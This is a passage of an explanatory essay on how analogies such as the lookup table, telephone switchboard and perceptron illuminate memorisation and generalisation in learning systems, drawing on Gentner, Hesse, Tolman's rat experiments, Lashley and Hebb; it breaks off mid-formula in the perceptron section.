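# Analogies for artificial intelligence and what they explain about how learning systems generalise

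## What must an analogy explain about a learning system?

People usually explain artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, by comparing them with something more familiar. Writers have compared language models to autocomplete, a library and a collage of other people's sentences. Psychologists earlier compared brains to telephone switchboards. Each comparison has a source, the familiar thing, and a target, the thing it is meant to explain. The comparisons differ most in what they imply a learning system does with something new.

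There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. Suppose an engineer picks half of them at random and gives those 5,000 sums, with their answers, to two systems as training data, the examples from which a system learns. One system copies every sum and its answer into a lookup table. The other learns column addition, with carrying. Both score 100% when she quizzes them on these sums, and she would learn nothing more by repeating the quiz. Then she asks for 37 + 48, a sum from the other half. The second system returns 85, but the first has no entry for that sum in its table. If it were designed to use the nearest stored sum instead, it might find 37 + 47 and wrongly return 84.

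The table memorises, which means it stores particular training examples in a form that lets it reproduce them. The adder generalises, which means it responds correctly to inputs that were not in the training data. One system can do both, just as a child who knows her times tables by heart can still multiply 13 by 17 on paper. Showing that a system has memorised some examples therefore does not prove that it cannot generalise.

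A system can also generalise to some inputs but not others. Suppose another adder uses only the last two digits of each number. It gets all 10,000 sums right, including the 5,000 that were not in its training data, but for 412 + 359 it returns 71 instead of 771. Three-digit numbers differ in kind from its training data, and such a difference between training inputs and later ones is called distribution shift. A claim that a system generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to which inputs.

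The engineer could open the table and look, but a neural network is harder to inspect. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs move closer to the answers in the training data. The result is a long list of numbers, none of them labelled "stored sum" or "carrying rule". Researchers do look inside networks, but the clearest evidence of what a network has learned is still its behaviour on inputs it has not seen.

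Language models add a complication because their training task sounds modest. Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the task, called next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next at every point in the text. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

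If the text contains "37 + 48 =", a model that has stored the completed line will give a high probability to "85", and so will a model that adds. Next-token prediction is a task, and recall and addition are both ways of doing it. Anyone who argues that a model only repeats what it has read because it only predicts the next token still has to show that it relies on recall.

### How a comparison carries information

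In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that drawing an analogy means claiming that a pattern of relations familiar from the source also holds in the target. Her first example is that a battery is like a reservoir. The analogy works because both store potential energy and release it to drive something else, whatever their shapes and sizes. Likewise, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and equally as 200 is to 400, even though 3 is much closer to 2 than to 200, because the analogy depends only on the second number in each pair being twice the first.

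Gentner's theory distinguishes attributes from relations. An attribute is a property of one object, such as being yellow. A relation holds between two or more objects, as when a planet revolves around the sun. A higher-order relation holds between relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. According to the theory, people interpret an analogy by matching up the objects, dropping the attributes and trying to keep the relations. They cannot keep all the relations, so they prefer those that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, which Gentner called the systematicity principle.

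Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system shows the rules at work. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. The sun's yellowness drops out at once. Two relations that look alike then meet different fates: the sun is more massive than the planet, and it is also hotter. People carry the first over to the atom and ignore the second. The reason, on Gentner's account, is that mass belongs to a system and heat does not. For the solar system that system is

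F = GmM/R² = ma = MA

where F is the force of gravity, G a constant, R the distance between the two bodies, m and a the planet's mass and its acceleration towards the sun, and M and A the same for the sun. Both bodies feel the same force, so the lighter one accelerates more, and that is why the planet goes round the sun. Change any one of these quantities and others must change with it. Temperature appears nowhere. For the atom, the size of the force is

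F = kqQ/R² = ma = MA

with electric charges q and Q in place of the masses in the first expression, and k another constant.

The two lines also show where the comparison can mislead. In the solar system, mass determines both the strength of the pull and how much each body accelerates in response. In the atom, charge determines the strength of the pull instead. A student who carries over the whole system, including gravity, follows the rules of analogy but gets the physics wrong. Science-Education-Research, a website on science teaching, reports a study in which more students named gravity than electricity as the force that attracts electrons to the nucleus.

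There is decent evidence that people read analogies this way. In one set of studies that Gentner describes, people wrote down what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. People wrote more about relations than attributes, though they did not favour relations when describing the objects individually. The comparisons they rated most apt were those for which they had written the most about relations. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) likewise report that adults tend to keep relations and omit attributes. People may rely less on relations when finding an analogy than when interpreting one. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, early research suggested that people tend to recall past cases by their surface features, though later researchers disputed this. If the early finding is even partly right,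 people faced with a machine that produces text would probably think first of other things that produce text, whether or not they work in a similar way.

The lookup table and the adder give the same outputs for the same inputs and get the same perfect score, but they differ in what causes the answer. The table's answer comes from a stored entry, while the adder's comes from an operation on the digits. A comparison that leaves out this causal relation may describe a learning system vividly without explaining how it learns.

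### What agrees, what differs and what nobody knows yet

Gentner's theory concerns how people interpret a comparison. To track how well a comparison holds up, philosophers of science use terms they owe mainly to Mary Hesse's work of 1963, though the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced them in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy is what the source and target share, such as having mass. The negative analogy is the known differences, such as the balls being coloured. The neutral analogy is whatever is not yet known to be shared or different, such as whether molecules and balls present the same cross section, or effective target area, when they collide.

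Balls that bounce around in a box push on its walls. If the same number of balls move at the same speeds in half the space, they hit each patch of wall twice as often, so the pressure should double. Gases do very nearly that at ordinary pressures and a steady temperature, so a neutral item moves into the positive column. But billiard balls do not attract one another, so a gas of them would have no reason to turn into a liquid, however cold it became. Steam condenses on kitchen windows because its molecules do attract one another, so another neutral item moves into the negative column. Measurements of the warm gas would have given little warning of this. The analogy worked under the conditions that had suggested it and failed outside them, much like the adder that reads only two digits.

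Hesse's columns also apply to the claim that a neural network is "just a big lookup table". Suppose a network has learned the engineer's 5,000 sums. The positive analogy is that it and the table both return the right answers to those sums. The negative analogy is that the table has no entries for other sums, while the network produces some output, good or bad, for any pair of numbers in the right format. Whether its output for 37 + 48 is right, and whether anything like addition produced it, is neutral until someone checks. People who call the network a lookup table are assuming that it resembles the table in these unchecked respects too.

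### Teaching, suggesting, justifying

How much the neutral column matters depends on what a person wants from the analogy. A teacher who compares the atom to the solar system already knows the physics, so they can use the comparison to introduce the atom and warn students where it fails. Someone explaining neural networks often cannot warn people as fully, because nobody has finished working out which parts of the analogy fail.

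A researcher may instead want ideas about what to test, and the neutral items are valuable for this. They can be useful even if they turn out to be false, but they can also waste a good deal of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts how some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks. Each element gives off light only at certain frequencies, its spectral lines, and these physicists searched the lines for the patterns that a vibrating fork would produce. The analogy misdirected their search for years, and quantum theory eventually gave an entirely different explanation of the lines.

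Analogies cause the most trouble when people use them as justification, offering the comparison as a reason to believe a conclusion about the target. They argue that because the source and the target are alike in certain known ways, and the source has some further feature, the target has it too. Benjamin Franklin argued like this in 1749. He listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Since pointed metal attracted the fluid, Franklin thought it would probably attract lightning too, and he proposed an experiment to find out.

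He was right to add that, because the form of an analogical argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately silly example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with gathering in groups.

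Gentner's systematicity favours connected systems over stray resemblances, but it does not reliably screen out such cases. The same encyclopedia entry considers an argument for life on Mars from the microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is freezing, as Antarctica is, while Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer, so the match with present-day Mars is more systematic. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the stronger candidate. Counting matched relations, even well-connected ones, does not show whether each one makes the conclusion more or less likely. Gentner, however, offered her rules as an account of how people generate candidate inferences, and said in a footnote that whether to accept those inferences is a separate matter.

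The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for accepting a conclusion drawn by analogy. In the source, the features already matched with the target must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument carries across, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target. John Norton, another philosopher of science, goes further and argues that particular facts about the case justify the conclusion, rather than any general rule of analogy. On either view, the decisive evidence comes from examining the target. For example, engineers can predict the stresses in a twisted beam from measurements on water in a system of pipes, and they may trust the result, within limits, because they have separate grounds for thinking that equations of the same form govern both.

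Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can add support of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the dispute in terms of Bayesian probability, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Hesse held that an analogy based on shared or similar properties could raise the probability of a conclusion. Bartha replies that the analogy is already part of what the person knew at the start. It can justify giving the idea a starting probability high enough to take seriously, but observing the analogy cannot then raise that probability. Bartha's position seems the safer one for learning systems, and it still lets analogies identify ideas worth testing. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran notes that people tend to argue by analogy in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, and neural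 networks are a fair example.

A perfect score on the training data doesn't show whether the network works like the engineer's lookup table or like the adder, because both answer every training sum correctly. The lookup table fails on new sums and the adder does not, so the same argument predicts that the network will fail if it starts from the lookup table and that it will succeed if it starts from the adder. Only testing the network on a withheld sum, or examining its mechanism directly, can show which of the two it resembles.

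A fair way to test an analogy for a learning system is to work out what it predicts for an input the system has never met, then see whether the system does that. The prediction must come first, because nearly any analogy can be stretched to fit a known result. A switchboard can connect only lines that are already wired in, and a collage holds only pieces cut from elsewhere, so both analogies, taken literally, rule out certain responses to new inputs. This is a strength, because an analogy that allows every outcome predicts nothing. The test also needs an input that was absent from the training data, which is hard to find when that data is a large part of the written web.

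## What did the telephone switchboard explain about the brain, and where did it fail?

A psychologist who trains a rat in a maze knows every path the animal has run there, and can easily build a new path it has never seen. Between the 1920s and the 1940s, American psychologists repeatedly ran such experiments, partly to find out whether a brain works like a telephone switchboard.

In a manual telephone exchange, the line from each subscriber's telephone ends at a socket on a board. When a subscriber lifts the receiver, a signal on the board alerts the operator, who plugs one end of a cord into the caller's socket and asks whom they want to call. She plugs the other end into that person's socket and rings them. When the call ends, she removes the cord, leaving no connection between the two lines.

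In this analogy, the caller is a sense organ and the incoming line is the nerve from it. The outgoing line is a nerve to a muscle, and the muscle is the telephone that rings. The cord is the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. On this view, learning means making some of these connections easier to use and others harder. The operator, who decides which cord goes where, has a less clear counterpart in the brain.

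### From Pearson's clerk to the automatic switchboard

Writers compared the brain to telegraph wires before telephone exchanges existed. In 1874, the psychologist Alexander Bain argued that a system of telegraph wires could represent exactly what happens in the brain (quoted in Delmore, 2025, *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*).

The statistician Karl Pearson developed the telephone analogy in *The Grammar of Science* (1892). He imagined a clerk in the central office and three kinds of caller. The first only ever calls one person, so the company has joined their wires permanently and the clerk never notices the calls. Pearson used this to represent instinct. The second always asks for the same number, and the clerk connects him without looking up from his magazine, which represents habit. The rest call for various reasons, so the clerk has to listen, search his lists and directories, and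 choose a suitable line.

That last case stood for conscious action. In Pearson's example, he knocks his knee. His hand might rub the bruise at once, or he might remember that arnica is good for bruises and that he keeps a bottle in a certain cupboard. When he remembers the arnica, stored impressions come between the sensation and the movement. Pearson warned readers not to press the analogy too far, because sensory and motor nerves do not seem to exchange functions, whereas anyone with a telephone can both make and receive calls.

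A few years later the French philosopher Henri Bergson, in *Matter and Memory* (1896), also compared the brain to an exchange, but his exchange had no directories. In the 1911 English translation, which Bergson revised in proof, the brain is "no more than a kind of central telephonic exchange". It lets a signal through or delays it, and adds nothing to what it receives. Bergson wanted to show that the brain does not manufacture pictures of the world. He thought it differed from the spinal cord only in being more complicated, with extra cells that open more routes from a sensation to a movement and so allow a choice between them.

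Pearson and Bergson both compared the brain to a telephone exchange, but Pearson's exchange is full of records and Bergson's has none. In both versions, something at the exchange selects a line. The psychologists who turned the comparison into a theory of learning tried to do without that selector. In 1943 Clark Hull of Yale, a leading American psychologist, described the brain as an "automatic switchboard" that routes impulses to muscles and glands.

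In its simplest form, switchboard theory holds that learning consists of acquiring connections from sensory cells to motor cells. Karl Lashley, a critic of the theory, argued in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930) that it implies each habit must depend on particular nerve cells that always take part in it, just as two telephones can be connected only by certain wires. He expected neurologists to object that he had oversimplified the theory, because a brain has an enormous number of cells that can help or block one another in many ways. He replied that however many connections a theorist adds, the explanation still depends on each cell having its own fixed function.

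The theory explained some reflexes. When physiologists separated an animal's spinal cord from its brain, touching a particular patch of skin set off particular muscles, and the scratch reflex worked in roughly this way. Lashley granted that the theory also clearly explained what the different areas of the brain might be, namely relay points along a route. It had also helped to keep mysticism out of psychology by explaining behaviour without appealing to a soul.

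The switchboard could also explain how rats learn a maze. In the standard experiment, a hungry rat wanders through the alleys once a day until it finds a box of food. It enters fewer blind alleys each time, and eventually it runs straight to the box in a few seconds. Some switchboard theorists put this down to frequency. A rat can miss any given blind alley, but it has to take the true path to reach the food, so it practises the right turns most. Others put it down to reward. They thought the relief of hunger strengthens the connections the rat has just used, and the right turns come closest in time to the food.

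Edward Tolman, who studied rats at Berkeley, summarised both versions in a 1947 lecture, published in 1948. He joked that on the second account, the contented part of the rat telephones the exchange and tells the operator to hold that connection because it was good. The joke is fair, because when a reward arrives after the rat has acted, something still has to select the right connection to strengthen. In a real exchange, the operator would do this.

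Tolman preferred to compare the brain to a map control room. He thought the brain turns incoming signals into a tentative map of routes and surroundings, which determines what the animal does. He also thought the nervous system is selective about which signals it lets in. A rat that runs a familiar maze perfectly could be using either a switchboard or a map, just as a lookup table and an adder both correctly answer the sums they were trained on. Tolman therefore collected experiments in which something changed after training.

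### Rats that learned without showing it

Blodgett, also at Berkeley, published the first of these in 1929. He ran three groups of rats through a maze of six units, once a day. The first group found food at the end every day. The second group first found food there on the seventh day, and the third group on the third day. Before then, the rats in these two groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run.

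The rats that first found food on the seventh day hardly improved before then, but their errors dropped steeply in the days just after. Neither account predicts this. If reward is what strengthens connections, these rats still had almost everything to learn on the seventh day, and their errors should have fallen from then on about as gradually as the first group's did. If frequency is enough, their errors should have been falling all along. Blodgett called the effect latent learning, because the rats had learned much more on the earlier runs than they had shown. Tolman and his colleague Honzik saw the same sudden drop in larger groups of rats, in a maze with 14 units where the food appeared on the eleventh day.

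A switchboard theorist could reply that perhaps the unrewarded runs did strengthen the right connections a little, and the rats only lacked a reason to hurry until there was food. This reply reasonably separates what an animal has learned from what it does, and it leaves Blodgett's result as only weak evidence against the switchboard.

The switchboard analogy does less well at explaining an experiment by Spence and Lippitt at the University of Iowa, which Tolman thought was probably the best of its kind. Rats ran a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. They had eaten and drunk their fill before each day's runs, so they had little use for either. They made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. After each run the experimenters put them in a cage with other rats, which was enough to keep them running. Then the experimenters made half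 of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first run afterwards, the hungry rats went more often to the food side and the thirsty rats to the water side.

The rats had practised both turns equally and received the same mild reward for each, so the connections for turning left and turning right should have been equally strong. They could not determine which way a hungry rat would turn. To explain the result, a theorist has to suppose that the rat had linked the left arm with food and the right arm with water while it wanted neither. These links connect one thing in the world with another and do not lead to a muscle. A theory that includes them may still be a theory of connections, but the switchboard analogy no longer fits it.

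Tolman took this result from a preliminary manuscript and reported that the difference was statistically reliable, but he didn't give its size. The source counts in the result's favour, because Spence's group at Iowa was, according to Delmore, on Hull's side of the argument, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

Tolman also described an experiment by Hudson, a doctoral student, who gave rats a single electric shock as they ate from a cup mounted on a striped pattern. Days or weeks later, most of them still kept away from the pattern, and some piled sawdust over it. Hudson noticed that the rats seemed to look round after the shock to see what had hit them, so he rigged the cage to make the lights go out and the pattern and cup drop out of sight at the moment of the shock. The lights came back on within about a second. A day later, many of these rats did not avoid the pattern, and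 some avoided another feature of the cage instead. They had been looking at the pattern right up to the shock, so they should have learned to avoid it if arriving together were enough to connect two signals.

Krech gave rats a problem with no solution. At each choice, the doors differed in position and lighting, and he changed the correct one at random. A rat would choose almost only right-hand doors for a time, then switch to left-hand ones, then to dark ones. Krech called these runs of choices hypotheses. Tolman read both experiments as signs that rats actively look for what matters. But he admitted that neither showed how much of its surroundings a rat takes in, which determines whether it can cope with a route it has never run.

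### When the route is blocked

Tolman distinguished narrow strip-maps, which join the animal's position to the goal by one simple path, from broad comprehensive maps, which cover a wider area and include how places lie in relation to one another. Someone who has learned to get to work by turning left at the church and right at the bank has a strip-map. On ordinary mornings she arrives on time, as does a colleague who knows that the office is towards the river. If the police close the road by the bank, she is lost, but the colleague can try another street.

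The two kinds of map therefore predict different behaviour when a route is blocked or the starting point is new, and a strip-map predicts much the same behaviour as a switchboard. Lashley had come across a striking case by accident in the 1920s. A couple of his rats that had learned a maze pushed back the cover near the start, climbed out, ran straight across the top to the food box and climbed down into it to eat.

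Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested this in 1946. Rats crossed a round table, entered a walled alley on the far side and followed a roundabout route to the food. They made 12 runs over four nights. Then the experimenters blocked the alley and replaced the rest of the route with paths that fanned out from the table, a layout that gave the sunburst maze its name. The rats ran into the blocked alley, came back and tried a few inches of nearly every path before each chose one.

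With the alley blocked, the rats clearly favoured a path that ended about four inches short of the food box's old entrance. Only one other path drew many rats, and it led at right angles towards the side of the room where they had been fed. Rats that had learned only to run ahead from the table would most likely have taken one of the paths beside the blocked alley. Tolman concluded that they had learned the direction of the food as well as the route to it.

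But there was a light near the food, shining down the last stretch of the original route. Delmore points out that it was there during both the training and the test, although several modern accounts leave it out. A rat could have found the best path by heading for the light, which requires no map. A switchboard would need only one connection for this, from the sight of the light to running towards it, and that connection would work just as well on a path the rat had never used. The light therefore weakens the evidence that rats know where an unseen goal lies, although it does less to explain the second most popular path.

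Ritchie then ran his own experiment, which better separates learning a place from learning a movement. He trained 50 rats on a T-shaped maze for 20 runs over seven days, half with food at the end of one arm and half with food at the end of the other. On the eighth day he rotated the table and starting path 180 degrees, so that the rats started from the opposite side of the room. He again blocked the central alley and offered a fan of paths. A rat that had only learned to turn left would now head for the wrong side of the room.

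Within seven minutes, 42 of the 50 rats had chosen a path and run to the end of it. They tended to take paths that led at right angles towards the side of the room where they had been fed, rather than straight towards where the food had been. Tolman concluded that the rats' maps were good enough to find the correct side of the room but not the exact place. This set-up had lights too, so a rat might have been heading for something it could see. The result is evidence against the idea that rats learn a fixed series of turns, but it doesn't establish much more. Some later experimenters have also failed to get rats to take new shortcuts, which makes the shortcut weaker evidence than latent learning.

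The map idea also has a problem. If a rat finds a new route, Tolman can say its map was broad, and if the rat fails, he can say its map was narrow. He partly fixed this by listing what makes maps narrow: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of the original path, and very strong hunger or frustration. With that list, an experimenter can predict the result before the test. For example, a rat that has run the same route 200 times should do worse when the route is blocked than a rat that has run it 20 times, even though the first rat looks better trained.

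Scholars also dispute what Tolman meant by a map. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) gives the usual reading, that he thought rats have an internal representation of space, which made him a founder of cognitive psychology, the study of what goes on in the mind between stimulus and response. Delmore argues that this reading is wrong and that Tolman remained a behaviourist, someone who explains behaviour without assuming that mental states are real. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again, and in 1959 he described such concepts as "merely an aid to thinking". He also ended the 1947 lecture by blaming racial hatred and war on narrow maps, which makes little sense if a map is a record of where things are in a room.

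Delmore argues persuasively that Tolman used the word "map" loosely, and some of Tolman's contemporaries thought so too. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl complained in 1954 that the maps were metaphors that hid gaps in his theory, though they agreed that his experiments were a problem for his rivals' theories. Tolman's statement that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain" is harder to read as a metaphor. Whatever he meant, it doesn't change which arm a thirsty rat chose in Iowa, and the switchboard can fail as an account of learning even if Tolman's map was only a figure of speech.

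Better evidence for maps came later, from inside the brain. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the rat's brain. These nerve cells fire most when the animal is at a particular location. In 1978 O'Keefe and Nadel based a theory of the hippocampus on these cells. Their maps were literally spatial, and they carefully distinguished them from Tolman's. In 2005 Hafting and colleagues described grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an area. Researchers have since looked for map-like representations in language models too.

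### Cutting the wires

Lashley challenged the switchboard analogy more directly. If a habit depends on particular connections, cutting them should remove it. He made injuries, or lesions, in the brains of rats and tested what the rats could still do.

Lashley found that small lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had no effect or only a brief one. Larger ones usually made the animal lose many habits together. In some of his experiments, the loss was proportional to the amount of tissue he had destroyed, and the tissue's location did not matter within wide limits. Long cuts that severed the connections between areas rarely did any harm he could detect. He had divided the cortex along the whole length of each hemisphere in the most capable rat he ever studied, whose IQ he gave as 309 on ten tests.

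The behaviour of uninjured rats was just as hard for the theory to explain. Lashley trained rats to tell apart solid white shapes on a black background. They could still do so when he swapped black and white, replaced the shapes with outlines, or even used broken outlines. In many of these cases the new picture stimulated none of the cells in the eye that the old one had, so the response stayed the same although the incoming lines were different. The outgoing lines varied too. A trained rat might gallop through a maze one day and shuffle through it the next, and a rat with an injured cerebellum, which coordinates movement, might roll through it, yet each took the correct path. Lashley also reported animals that performed a habit with limbs that had been paralysed throughout the training.

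A switchboard with one line for each stimulus could not generalise in this way. Lashley instead compared the cells of the cortex to the bank of lamps in an electric sign, where the same letters can move across different lamps. On this view, the animal responds to a pattern's proportions and contrasts, and it matters little which cells carry the pattern.

The lesion results support a weaker conclusion than this, as Lashley partly saw. He allowed that they might mean either that no cells are specialised for a habit or that the specialised cells are scattered widely and evenly through the cortex. In the second case, the connections still exist, but there are too many, in too many places, for a small cut to remove them all. A maze also gives a rat several cues, including sights, smells and the feel of its own turns. *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a textbook discussion, reports that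 some of Lashley's successors objected that even simple maze learning involves far more than linking one stimulus to one response. If a rat uses five cues and a lesion removes one, the rat can still use the other four, but a larger lesion will remove more of them.

According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley had concluded by 1950 that memories are spread through whole functional areas of the cortex and are not isolated connections between inputs and outputs. He had no alternative mechanism, and wrote that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning just is not possible".

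### Connections without fixed lines

Donald Hebb did his doctorate under Lashley and knew these results well. In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) described two kinds of theory about how a signal gets from the sensory to the motor side of the brain. In switchboard theory, the connections rigidly determine what an animal does. Field theory treats the cortex as a uniform mass of cells. In its extreme form, it denies that learning depends on connections at all and explains behaviour by how excitation is distributed over the mass. Hebb mentioned an anatomist who said that psychologists treat the brain as if it had no more fine structure than a bowl of porridge.

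He thought both theories lacked a process that could continue in the brain after the stimulus had stopped. Each implies that a signal passes promptly from the senses to the muscles, but an animal that is thinking, or doing something like it, may wait. Even rats, he wrote, behave in ways that their immediate sensations do not fully control.

Hebb's solution was the cell assembly. Cells that are repeatedly active at the same time strengthen their connections until they form a group in which activity can circulate for a while without further input. One assembly can then trigger the next, in what he called a phase sequence. Hebb kept the switchboard's connections, because they give experience something physical to change, but dropped the fixed line from a sense organ to a muscle. The cells of an assembly connect mainly with each other, and what the animal does depends on which assemblies are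 already active when the stimulus arrives. An assembly can lose some of its cells and still work, which fits the results of Lashley's lesions.

Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces these ideas through Hebb's unpublished papers. In his master's thesis, written 17 years before *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb proposed that an excited nerve cell comes to send more of its signal to other active cells and less to inactive ones. In a 1934 essay, he doubted that each stimulus has its own route through the brain. He suggested that excitation spreads out at every synapse, so two stimuli may excite many of the same cells. This overlap, he argued, would explain why animals respond to a new stimulus as they do to a familiar one.

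Suppose that a tone excites 100 cells in a rat's brain, and that the rat has learned to press a lever when it hears the tone. A slightly higher tone, which the rat has never heard, also excites 100 cells, including 70 of the same ones. The lever response then receives 70% of its usual input, which may well be enough to trigger it, even though nobody has installed a line for the new tone. If the rat gets food for pressing after the first tone and never after the second, it can learn to rely on the 30 cells that only the first tone excites. Connections can therefore generalise as long as each stimulus excites many cells and similar stimuli share some of them. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early trainable network, later implemented a version of this in a machine.

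In a 1957 public lecture, quoted in a book summary in *Psycoloquy's Call for Book Reviewers*, Lashley placed Hebb's theory closer to the theory of conditioned reflexes than any of its competitors, and rejected it. Hebb supposed that animals learn the many paths by which different stimuli lead to the same response, while Lashley thought that animals treat some stimuli as alike from birth. Lashley's rats treated a white triangle on black and a black triangle on white alike, though the two may activate hardly any of the same cells in the eye. If overlap explains this, it must arise further inside the brain, either through learning, as Hebb said, or in large part innately, as Lashley said. Their disagreement was no longer about the telephone exchange, because neither believed that each habit had its own line.

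### The latest technology

By then the comparison was familiar well beyond laboratories. The philosopher John Searle, who discussed the computer analogy in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, recalled that in his childhood people always assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard. He thought that because people do not understand the brain very well, they use the latest technology as a model for it. The neuroscientist Charles Sherrington thought the brain worked like a telegraph system, Freud often compared it to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and Leibniz compared it to a mill. Searle had heard that some ancient Greeks compared it to a catapult, and in his own time the obvious choice was the digital computer.

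The pattern is good evidence that people compare the brain to whatever is new and impressive at the time. A comparison's popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right. None of the earlier comparisons survived as an account of the whole brain, so there is some reason to expect that the current favourite will also turn out to be incomplete.

Searle's remark does not show that any particular comparison is false. People built pumps long before they understood the circulation of the blood, and the heart is nevertheless a pump. The remark also does not show which part of a comparison will fail. The switchboard explained the scratch reflex well, but psychologists found that it explained behaviour in the Y-maze badly when they trained rats and then changed what the rats wanted. Searle's remark would have been just as true in 1892, but Pearson could not have used it to decide whether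 to drop the clerk, the directories or the wires from his comparison.

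## How can a network of adjustable connections respond correctly to something new?

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described two views of how a brain remembers. On the first, the brain stores coded images and recognises a face by searching them for a match. Someone who knew the code could recover what an animal had seen from the traces in its brain, rather like developing a photographic negative. On the second view, which Rosenblatt chose, the brain may never store images at all. It works as an "intricate switching network" that retains experience as new connections, so the sight of a face sets off the right response along paths that earlier meetings have strengthened, without a search.

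This resembles the telephone exchange analogy, and Rosenblatt, who worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, cited both Hull and Hebb as recent examples of the view. But he derived from it a way to respond to something new, whereas an exchange cannot handle a call from a line that nobody has connected. He later explained in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) that he had started out looking for a mechanism that could produce Lashley's results, in which rats kept their habits after losing parts of the cortex.

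### How the perceptron works

A perceptron is a simplified model of a brain that engineers can build or simulate. In its simplest form, it has three stages. The first is a retina of sensory points, each either on or off. A square of light turns on the points it covers.

The second stage consists of association units, each with lines from several sensory points scattered at random over the retina. Some lines excite the unit and others inhibit it. The unit adds up the exciting signals, subtracts the inhibiting ones, and fires if the result reaches its threshold. Suppose a unit has four exciting lines, two inhibiting lines and a threshold of 2. If a pattern turns on three of the exciting lines and one of the inhibiting lines, the total is 3 − 1 = 2 and the unit fires. If the pattern also turns on the other inhibiting line, the total is 1 and the unit does not fire. Nobody decides what the unit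 should detect, and its lines from the retina never change.

The third stage consists of the responses, such as "square" and "circle". Each response receives signals from its own large, random set of association units. Each association unit has a numerical value that sets how strongly its signals count. When a pattern arrives, units fire throughout the machine and the responses compete. In one version, the response whose active units have the highest average value wins, then turns off the units that do not send it signals.

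Training changes the values. In Rosenblatt's simplest rule, a unit's value rises by 1 each time the unit is active while its response is on. The experimenter shows the machine a square and forces the response "square", so every active unit that feeds "square" gains 1. She then does the same with circles and the response "circle". She freezes the values before testing the machine.

As in switchboard theory, using a path makes it stronger. But no path is reserved for a particular square, because each square strengthens many units, each of which is also strengthened by many other squares.

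### Old stimuli and new ones

Rosenblatt distinguished two probabilities. Pr is the probability that the machine favours the correct response over a given alternative when the experimenter repeats a training stimulus in exactly the same position. Pg is the same probability for a new stimulus from one of the classes used in training. Pr can be high in a machine that only memorises, so Pg is the measure of generalisation.

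He first analysed what he called an ideal environment, by analogy with the ideal gas in physics. The experimenter shows the machine, say, 1,000 random patterns of lit points, and arbitrarily assigns the first 500 to one response and the rest to the other. The machine can learn to give the assigned responses, but Pg stays at 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, because nothing about a new random pattern could show which response it should get.

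He then replaced the random patterns with real classes, such as squares and circles. With these classes, Pg rose with training and approached the same limit as Pr. After enough examples, the machine was as likely to classify a new square correctly as one from its training.

An example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose the experimenter has shown the machine 100 squares and 100 circles, and now shows it a new square. Suppose a unit that fires for this square had a 0.30 chance of firing for any given training square and a 0.05 chance of firing for any given circle. The active units that feed "square" then have an average value of 100 × 0.30 = 30, and those that feed "circle" have an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5. Because the value for "square" is much higher, the machine responds correctly to a square it has never seen.

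If the square had been one of the 100 in training, its active units would all have fired for that square, and each would have had a 0.30 chance of firing for each of the other 99. Their average would be 1 + 99 × 0.30 = 30.7, so having seen the square before adds only 0.7 to a lead of 25. After a single training example of each class, having seen the square would have mattered much more, because the average on the correct side would have been 1 for a square seen in training and 0.30 for a new one.

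With random patterns, the chance of overlap is the same for any two different patterns, say 0.10. A new pattern then gets about 10 on each side, and any difference between the sides is due to chance. A repeated pattern gets 1 + 99 × 0.10 = 10.9 against 10, so the machine can still recognise it, but only by a small margin. With 10,000 patterns per response, the repeated pattern would get 1,000.9 against 1,000, and the random differences between the two sides would be about ten times as large. Rosenblatt likewise found that in the random environment, Pr falls back towards chance as the machine learns more patterns.

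He stated the general condition for success as

Pc11 > Pa > Pc12

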